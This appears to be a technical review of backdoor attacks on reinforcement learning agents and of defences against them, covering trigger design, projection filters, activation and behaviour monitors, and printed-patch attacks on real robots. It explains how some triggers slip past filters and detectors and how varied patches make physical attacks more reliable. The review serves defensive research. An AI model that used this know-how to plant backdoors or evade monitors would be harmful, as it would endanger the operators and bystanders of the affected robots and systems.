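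Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share outside the subspace determines recovery. The order of the four attacks is consistent with this, but four is a small sample, and each case comes from a separately trained controller. Elsewhere, the paper reports 7.5% instead of 22.1% for SleeperNets in what appears to be the same test.

The residual was also a poor detector of the three attacks that projection couldn't undo, with ROC-AUC scores between 0.52 and 0.62, close to guessing. TrojDRL's triggered observations had shorter residuals on average than clean ones. A small neural network distinguished triggered from clean observations perfectly, but it learned from labelled examples of both, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

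The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation to 24 numbers and then reconstructs it, is more practical because it needs only clean data. It can learn curved relations between entries, so it can reject combinations that a flat subspace accepts. However, its high recovery rates raise the same doubt as before, because the controller only has to return to its one good action.

### TooBadRL's triggers after projection

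When Li and colleagues ran the filter on TooBadRL's policies for Acrobot, Bipedal Walker, Pendulum and Hopper, the combined score fell by less than 6%, so the attack must still have succeeded at least 83% of the time.

They credit the optimisation of the triggers, but they tested no unoptimised triggers for comparison. They also don't say how many clean observations they used or how many directions they kept.

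The trigger's resistance to projection cannot come from its optimised value. Setting entry j to v changes only that entry, by v − sⱼ. The change lies along the same axis for every v, so the filter removes the same fraction of it whether v is an optimised value, a median or a maximum. The choice of v affects only the size of the change that remains.

If an entry of the observation vector never varies in clean observations, a change to it lies entirely outside the clean subspace, and the filter removes all of it. Such an entry also has a Shapley value of zero. TooBadRL ranks entries by Shapley value, so it avoids the triggers that the filter would remove completely.

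### Counting the unused directions

A simpler explanation is that images vary in only a few of their possible directions, whereas a short vector varies in nearly all of them, which leaves the filter little to remove. This is clearly true of Pendulum, where the three entries are the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity. All three vary as the pendulum swings up, so a rule that keeps every direction with some variation keeps all three directions, and the filter returns each observation unchanged.

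The same happens in CartPole, where all four entries of the observation vary. The trigger that sets the cart's velocity to 100 therefore has a residual of zero and passes the filter, although any range test with limits from clean episodes would reject it. In Pendulum, the filter also misses a sine of −1 combined with a cosine of 1. This pair breaks the rule that the two squares add up to 1, but the filter can't detect that because the rule describes a circle, and the smallest flat subspace that contains a circle is the whole plane.

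The argument can be made more precise. For a trigger that changes one entry, the squared share outside the subspace, averaged over all the entries an attacker could choose, is

(D − d)/D

In the three-entry example, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.64 and 1, and their average is 2/3. The table applies the formula to the observations discussed here.

| Observation | Entries (D) | Directions kept (d) | Average squared share outside |
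|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Boxing, from memory | 32 | 24 | 25% |
| Breakout, from pixels | 28,224 | About 20,000 | About 29% |
| Radio network | 160 | 20 | 87.5% |

The figures support only half of the explanation. A very short vector can leave the filter nothing to remove, but Breakout uses most directions, since the filter kept about 71% of them. A trigger on a randomly chosen pixel would, on average, have had less than a third of its squared length outside the subspace. The filter worked in Breakout because the attackers, who also designed the defence, put their square where it was almost entirely outside the subspace.

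A large share of unused directions doesn't guarantee that projection will work either. The radio network has by far the largest share, yet projection recovered little or nothing from three of the four attacks once the researchers stopped placing the triggers outside the subspace. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the filter for the radio network also discarded directions along which clean observations varied. The tuned patch of Cui and colleagues also still worked after projection in Atari.

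The explanation is still a guess for Bipedal Walker and Hopper, whose observations have more entries than Pendulum's. Some of these entries may be nearly constant or vary in fixed proportion to one another, which would leave a few directions unused. A user could also choose to discard more directions, but in a short vector these probably carry information the robot needs to stay upright.

Li and colleagues could settle the question by running the filter on the policies they trained with maximum, median and midpoint trigger values. If most of the change lies inside the clean subspace, those triggers should survive projection about as well as the optimised ones.

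## Natural-looking triggers in Breakout and checks on the network's response

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis trained a Breakout agent to stop moving whenever a brick near the middle of the wall appeared to be missing. They suspected that the projection filter would remove only triggers that look foreign to the game. It failed to remove this gap, so they looked for signs of a backdoor inside the policy network instead.

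### A gap in the wall

The training followed TrojDRL's strong targeted attack, with the gap in place of the grey patch. The project's code page, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of research software, describes the trigger as a block of 3×5 pixels and reports that the policy consistently scores high without it and very low with it. The training budget was 20,000 poisoned states, the same as TrojDRL's, so the gap can't have been much harder to learn than a corner patch. A closer comparison isn't possible because the researchers published scores only as curves and gave no attack success rate.

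A corner patch changes pixels that may never vary in clean play. A brick's pixels have two normal shades, one while the brick is there and one after the ball has knocked it out. A range test therefore accepts the gap if the clean record includes frames without that brick. If the brick is missing in a share p of the recorded frames, the gap's z-score is

z = √((1 − p)/p)

which stays below the usual threshold of 3 as long as p is above 10%.

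This brick also disappears in ordinary games and the agent keeps playing, so the policy must somehow distinguish the trigger from a gap made by the ball. It may use the surrounding bricks, since the ball usually reaches the middle of the wall only after clearing other bricks, while the trigger can appear in an otherwise intact wall. It may also use the trigger's size, since a brick covers only about ten pixels at this resolution and the trigger covers 15.

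This makes the label "in-distribution" doubtful. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis argue that the gap could plausibly appear in the game's observations, but add that the game's mechanics rule it out in practice. Under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, a pattern that the unmodified game cannot produce is out-of-distribution, however natural it looks. A monitor that checked observations against the rules of Breakout could probably catch the trigger. Bricks vanish only when the ball hits them, and they stay gone until the game refills the wall. A brick that disappears while the ball is elsewhere and returns a few frames later breaks both rules. The study didn't test such a monitor.

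### What projection did to the gap

The filter removes the part of each observation outside the clean subspace. It worked when the trigger was a 3×3 square in the corner of the screen, and the filtered agent scored slightly above its normal level. When the trigger was the gap, the agent's score stayed low however many clean observations the researchers used to fit the filter.

They then fixed the sample at 32,768 observations and varied the number of directions. With 20,000 directions, the filter neutralised the corner square and preserved normal play, but the agent still failed when the gap was present. Its score rose slightly with more than 25,000 directions but did not clearly improve further at 28,000. Little could have changed by then, because a filter that keeps 28,000 directions removes almost nothing from an observation with only 28,224 entries.

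The researchers' explanation is that the gap lies inside the clean subspace. This is easy to accept for a gap that also occurs in normal play, but it can hold even for an arrangement that the game never produces. Imagine a wall of only two bricks, where the ball can't reach the upper brick until the lower one has gone. Write 1 for a brick that is present and 0 for one that is missing:

| Frame | Lower brick | Upper brick | Occurs in clean play |
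|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 0 | No |

Frame D is a combination of the other three:

D = A − B + C

A subspace contains all sums and differences of its vectors, so it also contains D. The residual of D is therefore zero, and the filter passes it to the policy unchanged. Projection accounts for the changes that clean observations can make but cannot represent the order in which the game makes them.

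### Recording the network's activity

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation, for every observation. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis proposed recording these activations while no trigger is present and raising an alarm when too many of them later fall outside their usual range. The user needs access to the network but doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like.

They tested the idea in a lava grid world rather than in Breakout. The trigger was a cross formed by two lines of lava, and the policy network had 256 neurons. They first compared 3,682 observations with the goal in view to 3,219 with the cross in view, taken from 1,000 episodes of each kind. They ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups of numbers by their ranks, on each neuron. Many neurons responded differently to the goal and the cross at the 5% significance level.

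This is weak evidence of a backdoor. A green goal and a cross of lava look different, so a clean network would presumably respond to them differently too. The researchers had trained a clean agent but didn't report how it responded to the cross. With 256 tests at the 5% level, about 13 neurons would pass by chance.

The detector provides better evidence because it compares triggered episodes with ordinary ones. The researchers recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and set a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The best version used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. With these limits, 4% of ordinary activations fall outside, so on average between two and three of the 64 neurons are outside their limits even for a clean observation. The detector therefore counts the activations outside their limits and flags an episode only when the count passes a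 threshold.

This version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and falsely flagged 3% of those without one, for an F1 score of 0.94. The study reports a ROC-AUC of 0.96 in its introduction and a highest value of 0.98 in its results section.

A 3% false alarm rate is a bigger problem when triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 30 false alarms for every real one. The scores also apply to whole episodes, so they don't show whether the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava.

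The researchers tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each and used triggered episodes to find the best combination. A real user has no such episodes, but could still choose a threshold that gives 3% false alarms on clean data, without knowing how many attacks it would catch. The choice of limits may not matter much, since most pairs had a ROC-AUC above 0.95.

The result covers only one agent and one trigger, which is a more serious limitation. The researchers never ran the detector on the Breakout agent, so it is unknown whether the missing brick produces abnormal activations. In their Bentham's Gaze blog post, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, they describe the detector as able to identify even the most elusive backdoors, which goes well beyond this evidence.

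The researchers fitted the limits to episodes without a cross, but if a trigger is truly natural, a user who doesn't know what it is can't sort the episodes this way. If crosses appeared in more than about 2% of the recorded observations, the backdoor's activations would help to set the limits and could fall inside them. The method is therefore better suited to natural triggers that occur very rarely, such as a long sequence of wall colours.

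### How an ordinary observation can cause an unusual response

The two-brick wall also shows why the network's activity can reveal a trigger hidden in the observation. Suppose one neuron subtracts the upper brick's value from the lower brick's and outputs zero if the result is negative, as neurons in these networks commonly do.

| Frame | Lower minus upper | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A: both bricks present | 0 | 0 |
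| B: lower brick missing | −1 | 0 |
| C: both bricks missing | 0 | 0 |
| D: upper brick missing | 1 | 1 |

Both entries of frame D have normal values, and its residual is zero. But D activates a neuron that was never active in clean play, so a range test on that neuron's activation flags D immediately.

Backdoor training encourages neurons like this one because the policy has to take the target action in frame D and its normal actions in A, B and C, although D differs from A and C by only one brick. The network has to amplify that small difference somewhere between the input and the action. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues similarly describe a backdoor as a shortcut from the trigger to the target action through particular neurons.

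Real networks may not separate the two cases this clearly. The shortcut could use neurons that are also active in normal play, especially near the output, where a decision to stand still may produce the same activations whatever the reason. A detector that sets separate limits for each neuron could also miss an unusual combination of ordinary activations, just as a range test on the observation can.

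*TMT* (2026) applies a related idea to much larger networks, robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One part of its detector models the internal vectors that the policy makes from its input and feeds into its main network. The other part predicts how these vectors change from one layer to the next. A large error in either part raises an alarm. In a plot of the input vectors from three backdoored policies, the triggered inputs were shifted but still overlapped with the normal ones, so the detector also follows the vectors through the layers.

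The researchers fitted it to trigger-free runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on other tasks from the same set:

| Trigger | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| White patch in the image | 100% | 0.57% |
| Physical box in the scene | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| The word "carefully" and a red dot | 73.6% | 0% |

The box is the closest of these to a natural trigger because the camera films it like any other object, but it also caused by far the most false alarms. It is still a foreign object because it never appears in the recorded runs, unlike a cross formed from the environment's own lava. The detector is also complicated to use in practice, because it has to identify an attack during one of the tasks it was fitted to before it can select which layer to watch.

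### Three defences that judge behaviour

Three defences from 2026 examine the agent's behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu and colleagues) checks the policy's action probabilities. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang) measures how unfamiliar each combination of observation and action is. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues) searches a simulator for inputs that make the agent fail.

| Defence | Patches tested | State-vector triggers tested | Triggers made of other agents' actions |
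|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | 3×3 to 5×5 pixels, one patch that moves between corners, and textures | None | Yes |
| PolicyGuard | 3×3 to 6×6 pixels | None | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | 3×3 to 5×5 pixels, in four shapes | Sequences of wireless signals | Yes |

None of the three studies tested rare arrangements of ordinary objects, although Ashcraft and colleagues had published three suitable environments in 2025. The closest triggers they tested were opponents' movements in simulated contests between two robots. These count as in-distribution triggers because an opponent can make them without altering the victim's input. However, many were random joint movements that an opponent trying to win would be unlikely to make.

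### Action probabilities

At each step, BehaviorGuard calculates a drift score:

drift = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the policy gives action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. The score is half the sum of the squared z-scores. If it exceeds the 95th percentile of its clean-run values for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing about half of the agent's actions. Each replacement is the most common action at that time step in clean runs.

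Yu and colleagues' defence raised the average score with a 3×3 patch present from 33.1 to 517.8 in Breakout and from 2.1 to 18.2 in Pong, above the policies' normal scores of 445.3 and 16.9. When the patch moved around the four corners, the defence recovered 98% of the lost performance. In three contests where the opponent's actions were the trigger, an extended version detected 88% to 92% of attacks with 1% false alarms.

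The Breakout result is surprising because the replacement action depends on the time, not on where the ball is. This could work if the games all unfold in much the same way, but should work less well otherwise. Yu and colleagues accept that the defence may need recalibrating when conditions change.

The drift score also ignores the observation. Suppose there are four actions, and in clean runs each has an average probability of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Whenever the policy is certain of one action, its drift is

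½ (2.5² + 3 × 0.83²) ≈ 4.2

The score doesn't depend on which action the policy prefers or whether that action suits the situation. A backdoored policy that confidently stands still at the wrong moment would therefore get the same score as a clean one that confidently moves at the right moment. The defence has one advantage with natural triggers, since an ordinary-looking observation can't lower the score. But the defence works only if the backdoor makes the action probabilities unusual.

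It is also unclear where a defender would get the clean runs. The method relies partly on the finding that backdoored policies behave slightly differently from clean ones even without a trigger. Using this difference requires runs from a clean policy, which someone who has only downloaded a suspect policy may not have.

### Unfamiliar combinations of observation and action

PolicyGuard uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The model learns to predict rewards using 20,000 trigger-free episodes of the suspect agent, each up to 200 steps long. Its uncertainty is higher for combinations of observation and action that are unlike those in the recorded episodes. Because the model needs a complete episode as input, Guo and Huang fill in future steps with the endings of recorded episodes.

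PolicyGuard's average ROC-AUC was 0.856 for patch triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers based on opponents' actions in four contests. An older method, STRIP, reached 0.900 on the patches, but it needs the policy's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the chosen actions. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors in which an ordinary "if" statement switches to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appears. On these, STRIP scored 0.482, no better than guessing, and PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

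PolicyGuard judges single steps and was tested on the first four after the trigger appeared. An Atari agent usually fails only after at least seven bad actions, so an alarm within those four steps would leave time to intervene. False alarms are a bigger obstacle than timing. Against the Q-Incept attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both games. At that rate, an agent that chooses 15 actions a second would set off more than one false alarm every second. PolicyGuard also has no built-in response to an alarm.

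Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average, but the proof assumes that the model places them farther from its reference points than normal steps. This assumption is plausible for a patch that never appears in clean play, but it needs testing for a natural trigger. If the observation and action are both ordinary, only their combination can reveal the backdoor. Since the model also receives the observation, the patch results don't show how well it would recognise an inappropriate action by itself.

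### Searching for inputs that make the agent fail

Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator, but not the policy's weights or a record of clean observations. It searches for triggers using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Here, the promising sequences are those that greatly reduce the agent's reward. Once it finds a trigger, the defence checks for similar inputs while the agent runs and plans a replacement action when one appears.

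Chen, Chin and colleagues compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers. The table shows how often each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows are for a mobile network controller, where one phone sends a sequence of misleading signal measurements.

| Trigger | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's actions, Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% |
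| Opponent's actions, Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Wireless signals, backdoor responds almost every time | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Wireless signals, backdoor responds sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| Wireless signals, backdoor responds rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% |

Of the triggers tested in the three studies, the wireless signals are the most similar to the coordinate triggers used in control tasks. But they unfold over about ten steps, and a trigger that sets a single entry to a fixed value could be easier or harder to find.

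For Atari, the method divides each frame into 49 cells and covers them one at a time, filling each from its surroundings. If only one of the cells changes the agent's action when covered, that cell gets a vote. The cell with the patch received between 70% and 94% of the votes, depending on the patch's shape. The defence raised the average Breakout score under attack from 16.25 to 20.50, compared with 22.93 without a trigger.

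Projection did slightly better in the same test, with 21.46, so it can work well on a patch even though it fails on a missing brick. However, projection and BIRD each have identical published scores with and without the patch, including the standard deviations. For projection, this could happen if it removed the patch completely and the test games were the same. The match is harder to explain for BIRD, which retrains the policy, and one set of scores may be a copy of the other.

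Covering cells might also reveal the missing brick, because filling the gap from its surroundings would roughly restore the wall. The method could miss a cross of lava if each of its five squares had its own cell. Covering any one square could break the pattern and change the action, and the method discards frames in which more than one cell has this effect. Chen, Chin and colleagues cite the 2024 study and note that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect, but they don't test the missing brick or the cross.

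## Printed patches on a robot that also reads other sensors

An attacker who lays a printed patch on the floor controls only part of what a robot observes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* examines this with a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. Its policy receives a colour camera image of 84 × 84 pixels and 36 lidar distances, one for every 10° around the robot. The attacker can change the image by putting something in front of the camera, but the lidar readings depend on where the robot is. TrojDRL's grey patch didn't have this problem, because the screen was the Atari policy's only input.

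### How other readings can block a trigger

The policy's convolutional layers process the image, and two further layers combine the result with the lidar distances to produce a motion command. The response to a patch can therefore depend on the lidar. Suppose that the backdoor makes the robot turn right whenever

2p − 3c > 0

where p is 1 if the patch is in view and 0 otherwise, and c measures how close the nearest obstacle on the right is, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). If c is 0.3 when the patch appears, the sum is 1.1 and the robot turns. If c is 0.9, the sum is −0.7 and the same patch has no effect.

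An attacker might not notice this in training. If c stayed below 0.5 in every poisoned state, the backdoor would work every time in the simulator, and the network would never have to learn to ignore c. On the real robot, the patch could easily appear next to a closer obstacle.

### A family of patches instead of one

The researchers train the policy on many different patches. They generate these with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn random noise into a new pattern each time. The policy learns to respond to the whole family of patterns. To attack the robot, the researchers generate one pattern from this family, print it and put it on the floor.

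The attack starts from a policy that can already navigate and continues its training with the patch inserted in the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The paper assumes that the attacker can only insert patches into the training data. But the method also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target action, which requires control over the training algorithm.

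To explain why varied patches help, the researchers argue that

Var_s[ E_p ℓ(p, s) ] ≤ Var_s[ ℓ(p₀, s) ]

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the target action, s is the lidar readings, p is a patch from the family, and p₀ is a single fixed patch. In words, the average error over many patches should depend less on the lidar readings than the error for one patch does.

This isn't true of every fixed patch. A patch that works equally well with all lidar readings has zero variance, and no average can have less. Each trial also uses only one printed patch, so the average over patches doesn't describe what happens in that trial. In the example above, showing the network ten different patches would change nothing if each set p to 1, because the backdoor would still fail whenever c exceeded 0.67. Showing the patches with more varied lidar readings would address the problem directly.

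### Results on the TurtleBot3

The researchers trained every policy in the Gazebo simulator and tested it on the real robot. The target behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight towards an obstacle and stopping. A clean trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision, and an attack succeeded if the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the patch. All attacks used the same poisoning rate and the same simulated variations in how the patch looked.

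| Attack | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The paper doesn't give the number of trials. If 83.5% is a simple share of trials, there were at least 79, the smallest number that gives that percentage. With 79 trials, the true rate could be about 8 points higher or lower. The lead over BadRL would then be real, but the two-point drop in clean success under PPO could be due to chance.

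The paper also doesn't report how a clean policy reacts to the patches. A robot that steers around obstacles turns left and right anyway, so some of the baselines' successes may be coincidences.

The researchers then changed one part of their PPO attack at a time:

| Version | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% poisoned | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
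| No simulated changes in the patch's appearance | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Poisoned steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| Full method, 10% poisoned | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Full method, 15% poisoned | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Replacing the family with one fixed patch had the largest effect, nearly halving the success rate. Tripling the poisoning rate added only six points and lowered clean success by almost eight.

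### A foam cross in front of two other robots

Rathbun and colleagues also tested their Daze attack on real robots. A TurtleBot2 had to wait at an intersection until another robot had crossed, and a Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. Both policies received only depth images, which record distances instead of colours, so neither had a second sensor beyond the attacker's influence. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. The researchers slightly varied its position, size and depth values in the simulator.

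| Attack in simulation | TurtleBot2: attack success | Fetch: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Daze | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| TrojDRL, adapted | 65.5% | 5.4% |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 99.8% | 74.5% |

For the real robots, the researchers published videos and the velocities recorded in a couple of runs, but no success rates. With the foam in view, the TurtleBot2 drove forward with hardly any turning. In one video it began to stop, but when the foam came into view it carried on and crashed into the other robot. The Fetch turned left almost continuously, hit a wall and dropped the ball. These runs show that a backdoor can still work when the agent is moved to a real robot, but not how reliably. The researchers had surrounded the test area with flat walls to keep background objects out of view and match the simulator.

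### Competing explanations for the same numbers

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* attributes the weak results of earlier attacks on the TurtleBot3 to the lidar readings, which the attacker can't control. An earlier version of the paper reports the same success rates but attributes them to a safety controller that filters the robot's commands. The published experiments don't show which explanation is right, because none of them removes the lidar or switches off the controller while keeping the attack the same.

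Continuous motion commands could also be part of the reason. TrojDRL was designed for games with a few discrete actions, and its adapted version did badly on the Fetch task even in simulation and without lidar. The adapted SleeperNets did well on the simulated TurtleBot2 and Fetch tasks, but its average success rate was at most 7.5% in Rathbun and colleagues' three MuJoCo tasks, which also have continuous actions. Its 21.3% success rate on the TurtleBot3 under PPO may therefore have nothing to do with the lidar. The paper doesn't report success rates from Gazebo, which would show whether the backdoors failed during training or only on the real robot.

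*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares triggers in simulation and on a real robot arm. The policies it tests read camera images, written instructions and the arm's joint positions, and learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. In simulation, visible objects and an unusual starting pose worked about equally well as triggers, mostly between 80% and 90% of the time. On the real arm, visible objects worked in 36% to 76% of trials, depending on the task and model, and the starting pose worked in 90% to 98%. Any failed task counted as a successful attack, and the backdoored arms failed in up to a quarter of trials even without a trigger, so the lower figures overstate the effect of the visible objects.

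This suggests that the camera's view of the trigger is a large part of the problem. Joint sensors return nearly the same numbers in every room, while an object looks different when the light or viewpoint changes. The pose is also a coordinate trigger that needs no access to the data, since a maintenance technician could set it by hand. An attacker can combine both channels in one trigger, as in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), where the backdoor needs an unusual pose and a change to the image.

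### Distance, angle and light

The TurtleBot3 tests varied the robot's starting direction, but the paper doesn't break down the results by distance, viewing angle or lighting. The only evidence of their effect is indirect. During training, the researchers changed the patch's brightness and contrast by up to 30% and sometimes covered part of it. Training without these changes reduced attack success from 83.5% to 56.7%, so the patch's appearance affects how well the attack works.

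Training seems to have covered distance less well. The appendix describes shrinking or enlarging the patch and then returning it to its original 16 × 16 pixels, which alters the detail in the patch but not its size in the image. A real patch that is 16 pixels wide at one metre is about 32 pixels wide at half a metre, and it moves down the image as the robot approaches. The high success rate suggests that the policy responded to the patch despite these changes, or that it responded when the patch happened to be about the right size.

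*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that image backdoors become much less effective when the trigger's place or appearance differs from training. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that fixed patterns also had low success in physical tests of object detectors, networks that locate things such as cars and people in an image. Activation was considerably more reliable when the trigger was a natural object, such as a basketball, and its appearance was varied in training. Neither study involved uncontrolled lidar readings, so their results also support the simpler explanation that varied patches help because a patch looks different from one camera image to the next.

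### What a monitor would see

The printed patch complicates the usual distinction between trigger families. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues associated out-of-distribution triggers with an attacker who alters the sensor's output. The patch is out-of-distribution in the simulator, which never produces it by itself, but the attacker can add it by putting a sheet of paper on the floor, without altering the sensor's output. Whether a trigger occurs naturally is therefore a separate question from whether it requires access to the sensor data.

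*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tests no observation check or other defence. A monitor could not rely on searching for a known pattern, because the next patch may look different. A range test doesn't require a known pattern, but it works best on pixels that rarely change, and a moving camera has few of those. A plain grey floor might be an exception, because the patch covers 256 pixels at its training size, about 28 times as many as a 3×3 patch, and bright colours could stand out against the grey.

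A policy that responds to many printed patterns may also be easier to trigger by accident, for example with a leaflet or a floor marking. The study reports no trials with harmless patterns on the floor, which would be a simple way to test this.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, describe a defence that doesn't depend on a particular pattern. They trained two industrial arms on poisoned demonstrations, with ordinary workshop objects as triggers, and the attack succeeded in 8 to 10 of every 10 trials. Their defence looks for parts of the camera image that influence the policy but are irrelevant to the task, and covers them before the policy acts. In a sorting task with the defence, the attack still succeeded in one of five trials, but the arm completed the task in all five, so it must have recovered after the attack. The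 method would be harder to apply to the TurtleBot3, because any part of the floor may matter to a robot that has to drive across it.

### Comparing the camera with the lidar

A monitor could also check whether the sensors agree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) says one such defence, LIFE, is well suited to catching simple fake objects in lidar data, because the camera doesn't show them. A printed patch on the floor doesn't create this kind of disagreement, because the TurtleBot3's lidar scans horizontally above the floor and misses every flat marking, harmless or not.

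An agreement check would be more useful against a patch that an attacker inserts digitally. If the patch stays in the same corner of the image while the lidar shows the robot is moving, it can't be an object on the floor. The check would need tolerance because the camera takes 22 to 24 images a second, while the lidar completes only about seven scans. If the robot turns at 90° per second, its surroundings shift by 13° between scans, which is more than the 10° between neighbouring readings. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) warns that harmless scenes can also cause disagreement. In poor light, for example, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects.

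Comparing the robot's actions with the lidar readings seems more promising for printed patches, because the patch doesn't change those readings. A robot driving at 0.2 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 centimetres away would hit it in 1.5 seconds, which is enough time for about ten scans. A separate program could stop the robot without any information about the trigger. A wrong turn would be harder to recognise, because left and right turns can both be reasonable ways around an obstacle. Even stopping the robot before a collision needs testing. According to the earlier version of the TurtleBot3 paper, a safety controller was active during the trials, but the paper's pictures show the robot driving into an obstacle.
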